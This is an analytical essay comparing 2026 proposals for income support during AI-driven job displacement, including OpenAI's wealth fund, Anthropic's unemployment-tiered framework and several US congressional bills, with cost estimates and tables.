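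Cost is another obstacle. At a 4% yearly return, paying each American adult $12,000 a year would require $300,000 in capital per adult, or about $81 trillion, more than all listed US companies were worth at the end of 2025. If AI raised the value of shares tenfold, a $30,000 stake per adult acquired beforehand would be enough. Those stakes would still cost the government about $8 trillion, roughly one and a half times federal revenue in fiscal year 2025, unless it made companies hand over shares without payment.

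## The AI transition plans, compared with this record

A capital stake for every citizen is also the best-known idea in OpenAI's April 2026 plan for an economy transformed by AI. Anthropic published its own plan in June, and members of Congress released several bills between June and October. The fate of earlier programs suggests five questions about each proposal: what event starts the payments, who has to decide, where the money comes from, whether a delivery system exists, and who would defend the program later.

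### OpenAI's wealth fund and automatic safety net

OpenAI's 13-page paper contains 20 ideas, 11 of them about the economy. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company's accompanying announcement, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory." Several would cost the government little, such as giving workers a say in how their employers use AI. Three could redistribute income on a large scale: a public wealth fund, a safety net that expands automatically, and a shift in taxation.

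The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points out that OpenAI does not specify how to seed the fund. It leaves that for policymakers and AI companies to work out together, although everything else depends on it. A $1 trillion fund earning 4% a year could pay each American adult only about $150 a year.

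The automatic safety net would require only one vote in Congress, before the crisis. Quartz reports that income support, wage insurance and cash payments would start when measures of AI-related job loss crossed defined limits, and would wind down as the labor market recovered. This could prevent the kind of lapse that ended the monthly child payments in 2021.

But someone would have to measure AI-related job loss, which economists still can't do reliably. Payments could also end while unemployment was still high if the rule compared unemployment with recent years, as the existing rule for extended benefits does, because high unemployment would by then have become normal. OpenAI has published neither the limits nor the size of the payments, so Congress could not yet turn the idea into law.

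OpenAI would shift the tax base from payrolls toward corporate income and capital gains, and might tax automated labor, according to Fortune (2026). The company warns that AI could shrink the payroll tax revenue that funds Social Security and other programs. It does not specify any tax rates.

OpenAI's advice on the order of steps is more practical. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* recommends first making sure that unemployment insurance, food stamps and Social Security work at scale, and only then defining the automatic additions.

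### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) groups its recommendations by three levels of US unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. Fortune (2026) reported that the rate was 4.3% when Anthropic published the framework. It had fallen to 4.0% by November.

Anthropic wants the measures for 5% to start before any disruption is visible. The main one is a capital account for every American. A 2025 law already gives each child born from 2025 through 2028 an account with $1,000. Anthropic would make these accounts permanent, extend them to young workers and people in exposed occupations, and eventually cover all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain or move, and the accounts could include shares in AI companies.

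Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term. At a 7% yearly return, $1,000 would take about 84 years to grow to $300,000, enough to pay someone $12,000 a year at a 4% return. Larger deposits or a very large rise in AI share prices would shorten the wait, but someone who lost a job in 2030 would get little from an account opened in 2027.

The other measures for 5% include wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, and tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of laying them off. Anthropic acknowledges that wage insurance had less encouraging results in Canada and Germany than in the United States, and that paying companies to keep workers can prop up unproductive companies.

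At about 10% unemployment, Anthropic would expand unemployment insurance and reform the trigger for extended benefits so that they start automatically and uniformly across states. It would add "basic needs relief," a monthly payment for people who have used up their unemployment benefits and for new workers, such as graduates, who can show that they have searched for a job without success. It would also support government rules that slow displacement, provided that they apply to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors.

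Basic income appears only at the highest level of Anthropic's plan. Anthropic would first lengthen unemployment benefits and gradually move everyone toward the same payment, regardless of past earnings. Basic income, wealth funds and shares for workers are "candidate mechanisms" that might follow. Possible funding sources include higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use. Anthropic says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for this level.

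Turning unemployment benefits into a common floor is probably the most realistic route to a basic income in any of these plans, because governments tend to change existing programs more readily than they create new ones. But a common floor would cut benefits for people who used to earn more, giving laid-off professionals a reason to oppose it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that the government could fund a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. He also complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes within months. That is a good reason to pass laws early, yet Anthropic leaves its largest measures to a Congress that would have to act during an unprecedented crisis.

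### What Anthropic's thresholds would mean in practice

Anthropic does not say which historical peak it means. US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933. Gizmodo assumes that "unprecedented" means more than 25%, which would be over 40 million people in today's labor force. The table shows how long unemployment would take to rise from 4% to each level.

| Yearly rise in unemployment | Time to 5% | Time to 10% | Time to 14.8% | Time to 25% |
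|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2 years | 12 years | 22 years | 42 years |
| 2 points | 6 months | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 5 points | 2 months | 14 months | 2 years | 4 years |

If unemployment rises slowly, many people could be out of work for a decade before the measures planned for 10% unemployment begin. A fast rise would leave Congress little time to act between one level and the next. At two points a year, unemployment would go from 10% to the 2020 peak in under two and a half years, whereas Congress took nearly six years after the 1929 crash to pass the Social Security Act.

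The unemployment rate can also fall while conditions get worse, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose 17 million people are unemployed in a labor force of 170 million, a rate of 10%. If 5 million of them stop looking, the rate drops to 7.3% even though nobody has found a job. Anthropic also recommends watching labor force participation, wages and labor's share of national income, but it does not explain how those figures would change the response.

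The young workers whom AI seems to have affected first would wait longest for help, because Anthropic reserves basic needs relief, the measure that would help them most, for a national threshold of 10%. Congress could create this relief now without a national threshold by letting each person qualify through their own failed job search. Paying two million people $1,000 a month would cost $24 billion a year, less than 1% of the cost of paying every adult the same amount.

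### Altman's shares and Musk's checks

Altman helped pay for the $1,000-a-month trial in Texas and Illinois, but his recent proposals emphasize ownership more. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, contrasts Altman's proposal that people own a share of the productivity AI generates with Musk's call for a government-funded "universal high income." Altman had already proposed a form of shared ownership in a 2021 essay, in which large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, into a national fund.

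A 2.5% annual tax paid in shares would collect $25 billion a year from a company worth $1 trillion, or about $93 for every American adult. Applied to all listed US companies, worth roughly $70 trillion, it would collect about $6,500 per adult. A meaningful payment would therefore require taxing ordinary companies as well as AI companies. The tax would be heavy, since 2.5% of a company's value is more than a third of a 7% yearly return, and pension savers would bear part of it.

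If companies paid the tax in shares instead of cash, a growing company with little profit could still contribute. Citizens could also gain from AI even if the company never paid a dividend. But Congress would have to create the tax and then resist companies' requests to lower it.

Musk wants the federal government to send people money, and has argued that AI and robots will produce so many goods that the payments need not cause inflation. The reasoning is that prices need not rise if the supply of goods grows as fast as spending. This could hold for products that robots make, but robots can't increase the supply of land in Manhattan. Until the extra goods exist, large payments could also cause the kind of inflation that eroded the value of Iran's payments.

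Musk has proposed no bill, payment amount or tax for the idea. Paying every American adult $100,000 a year would cost $27 trillion, more than four-fifths of what the country now produces. His proposal therefore depends on enormous economic growth before payments could begin, but displaced workers would need money from the start.

### What politicians have proposed

Other public figures do not see UBI as the answer. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary who now heads the organization RAISE US, wants the government to help workers move into an AI economy. She has endorsed Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), which would have the AI industry pay into an AI Horizon Fund for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers also support the bill, so its programs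 would start with organized defenders, which Trade Adjustment Assistance lacked in its last years.

In Britain, the investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that people in industries that AI disrupts might need some form of UBI alongside lifelong training. He made clear that this was not government policy. Germany's governing parties agreed in October 2025 to replace the basic benefit for jobseekers with a stricter one that would stop payments to people who repeatedly miss appointments. That reform was not about AI, but it shows how far German ministers would have to shift their position to accept an unconditional income.

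The most detailed proposals for AI taxes are in the US Congress. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax on large AI companies that would rise with unemployment. Each company would pay tax on its AI revenue or on the value of the tokens (fragments of text) it sold, whichever was higher. A company that sold its models cheaply to win customers would still owe tax on what the tokens were worth.

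The revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs rather than give people cash. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Paying for jobs fits the polls, in which more Americans supported using an AI tax for training or jobs than for a UBI. Casar's bill also provides more money as more people need it. But it has a problem similar to one in Trade Adjustment Assistance. A company that runs a freely available model would owe the tax only if it used the model to cut labor costs, and officials would have to establish whether it had.

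Senator Bernie Sanders would go further. His bill would tax AI companies to create a sovereign, or public, wealth fund, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would pay dividends and spend money on housing and other public needs. The bill would require certain AI companies to transfer half of their equity to the government, and a congressional report warned that this could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). If the companies were worth $5 trillion in total, half would be $2.5 trillion, and a 4% return would provide about $370 a year for each adult.

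Sanders and President Trump have both expressed interest in public stakes in AI companies (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026). Trump has talked of making Americans rich this way (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). That makes a wealth fund one of the few proposals with some appeal in both parties. But a government can own shares without paying citizens a dividend, as Norway does.

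The bill closest to ordinary unemployment policy is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October. Blake reports that it would lengthen benefits when unemployment is high, set national minimum standards, and cover more kinds of workers. Its cosponsors include Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer.

By early December 2026 none of these bills had become law, and no national legislature appears to have enacted income support tied to AI displacement. The American bills will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass until January 2029.

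### The five questions side by side

| Proposal | What starts it | Who must decide | Source of money | Delivery system | Likely defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automatic safety net | A measure of AI job loss, with no limit set | Congress, once, in advance | Taxes on capital and perhaps automation, no rates | Mostly exists | People receiving aid |
| OpenAI: wealth fund | Investment returns | Congress, and later whoever sets the dividend | Not specified | Needs a list of eligible citizens | All citizens, if it pays them regularly |
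| Anthropic: about 5% | A new law, as soon as possible | Congress | Mostly public money, with AI shares as an option | Accounts and training exist | Account holders, employers |
| Anthropic: about 10% | State unemployment for extended benefits, new laws for the rest | Congress | Public budgets | Exists, but outdated | Unemployed people |
| Anthropic: above past peaks | Unprecedented unemployment | A future Congress | Several possible taxes | Partly exists | Perhaps a large share of voters |
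| Musk: universal high income | Not specified | A future Congress | Federal government | The tax agency could send checks | Everyone |
| Wyden's bill | State unemployment | Congress | Federal budget | Exists, but outdated | Unemployed people |
| Senator Mark Kelly's bill | A new law | Congress | The AI industry | Training programs exist | Unions, trainees |
| Representative Greg Casar's bill | A new law, with higher taxes if unemployment rises | Congress | Tax on AI companies | New agency | People in the new jobs, local governments |
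| Sanders's bill | A new law, then investment returns | Congress, and probably the courts | Shares in AI companies | Needs a list of eligible citizens | All citizens, if it pays them regularly |

The AI transition plans are weakest on money and timing. The proposals with reliable funding mostly help people between jobs, while those that might replace wages for years depend on taxes that nobody has set. Delivering payments is less of an obstacle, as the speed of the pandemic checks showed.

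The proposals to pay everyone would have the most potential defenders, although such support has not kept Alaska's payment large. Unemployment insurance has fewer recipients at any one time, but it doesn't need renewal.

### More money for trials

The companies have committed more definite sums to research than to income support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, Anthropic promises $200 million for large trials and evaluations of public policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship program. Siddarth and Zaremba write in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $250 million to better economic statistics, help for workers during the transition, and pilots of longer-term policies.

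OpenAI has given 14 outside projects a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). More than 400 people and organizations responded to its call for proposals. The projects run for six months and will report in 2027.

The two large funds total $450 million, nearly as much as American guaranteed income pilots paid out between 2017 and 2025 without producing a national program. Another $450 million spent studying how people behave when they receive cash would probably not produce one either, because a lack of such evidence has rarely been the reason governments didn't adopt a program.

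Some of the planned work addresses more useful questions. Siddarth and Zaremba want to establish how new policies would be financed and which institutions would run them, which earlier pilots mostly ignored. They also suggest that tax rates or dividends could adjust automatically to signs such as a fall in labor's share of income. An OpenAI grant to the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will fund work linking measurable signs of disruption to particular policies, which could supply the thresholds missing from OpenAI's own plan.

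The Progressive Policy Institute will use another grant to develop "livelihood insurance," which would pay out when an entire occupation changes. A translator would not have to prove that AI had taken her clients, only that she was a translator when demand for translators collapsed. But the insurance might also pay translators who were doing well, and officials would have to decide where one occupation ends and another begins.

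The kind of organization that hosts a trial may matter as much as the policy it tests. If a state unemployment agency rather than a charity tried out faster payments or a benefit for new graduates, it could continue them with its own staff and computer systems.

### The case for acting in stages

Anthropic can reasonably defend leaving the largest payments until last, because nobody knows whether AI will cause a temporary shock, a lasting fall in demand for workers, or neither. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes an economic model the company built in which readers can enter their own expectations about AI. Paying for a UBI while unemployment is 4% would be hard to justify as a response to job losses that may never come.

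The right policy also depends on how long the disruption lasts. A tax credit for employers that keep their workers could save jobs in a short disruption. Anthropic warns that in a lasting one, such measures could strengthen the link between income and employment just when society needs to loosen it. The company expects to phase some of them out. That may be harder than it expects, since employers would defend a credit they had received for years.

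Anthropic also wants some changes now: faster statistics on how companies use AI, a government unit to track the effects, and modern computer systems for unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, many states took months to carry out emergency benefit extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly. These improvements would be worthwhile even if AI displaced very few workers.

But uncertainty is a better reason to pass conditional laws than to wait. Congress could approve the payments and taxes now and have them take effect only if unemployment rose above set thresholds. The law would cost little if mass displacement never happened, and in a crisis the payments would start without another vote. Anthropic proposes this approach for extended unemployment benefits but not for basic income.

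Conditional laws have weaknesses too. Politicians get little credit for a benefit that nobody receives yet, and an inactive program has no recipients to defend it from repeal. Legislators might also write a rule for the wrong kind of crisis, as they did with extended benefits. But a later Congress could correct a badly chosen number more easily than it could design a whole program in an emergency.

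Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that political energy over AI and jobs is growing without workable policy to direct it toward. The 2026 bills partly fill this gap, since they contain tax bases, agencies and triggers that Congress could debate. But they mostly offer training, jobs or longer unemployment benefits. If a crisis came before anyone had drafted a workable income program, politicians would probably choose something simpler, such as a ban on automating certain jobs.

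### Whose interests the company plans serve

Critics suspect that the AI companies are more interested in their reputations than in redistribution. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes that OpenAI released its paper while facing growing competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that other critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism." Talk of a distant new social contract can distract from rules that would bind a company this year.

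Companies could also benefit from the policies themselves. OpenAI's proposed "Right to AI" would treat access to AI as essential infrastructure, which could mean public money for OpenAI's products. If a public fund owned AI shares, the government, and perhaps millions of voters, would lose money whenever regulation lowered the companies' profits. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable.

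The details partly fit this suspicion, because the companies are least specific about the taxes they themselves would pay. OpenAI gives no rate, and Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but doesn't say how much that is. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) presented the company's policy ideas as meriting further study. Eight months later, the company still described the most redistributive ones that way.

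But self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong. A better trigger for unemployment benefits would help people no matter who suggested it, and Anthropic's support for government limits on the pace of displacement could reduce its sales. Gardels shares some of the distrust but thinks OpenAI's plan deserves to be taken seriously because politicians had produced nothing as comprehensive. Amodei says Anthropic intends to put substantial money behind its framework. If the company spent some of it lobbying for a specific tax on itself, that would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than a promise to pay a fair share.

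### Which measures depend least on future politicians

Better statistics and modern benefit systems need the fewest political decisions. Agencies already have the authority to do most of this work and mainly lack money. States can also adopt the more responsive trigger for extended benefits without waiting for Congress.

Reforming unemployment insurance and bringing back wage insurance would each take one law, after which payments would continue without another vote. Wyden's bill and Anthropic's measures for 5% and 10% unemployment contain most of what Congress would need. The same would be true of basic needs relief if Congress passed it now: it would not need another vote later. If Congress waits for 10% unemployment, the relief will depend on whoever holds power then.

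OpenAI's automatic cash payments would be equally secure once enacted, but Congress would first have to choose a statistic, a threshold, an amount and a tax. Supporters of redistribution are most likely to disagree with one another about those four choices.

Capital accounts are easy to start but take decades to grow large enough to matter. During that time, successive governments could stop the deposits, tax the gains or let holders spend the money early. A wealth fund faces similar risks, and legislators might also have to approve its dividend each year. AI taxes could begin sooner, but companies would contest them in Congress and possibly in court.

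Anthropic's measures for unprecedented unemployment and Musk's universal high income depend almost entirely on future politicians, who would have to decide who gets paid, how much, for how long and who pays for it. These are the only proposals meant to replace wages for a large part of the population.
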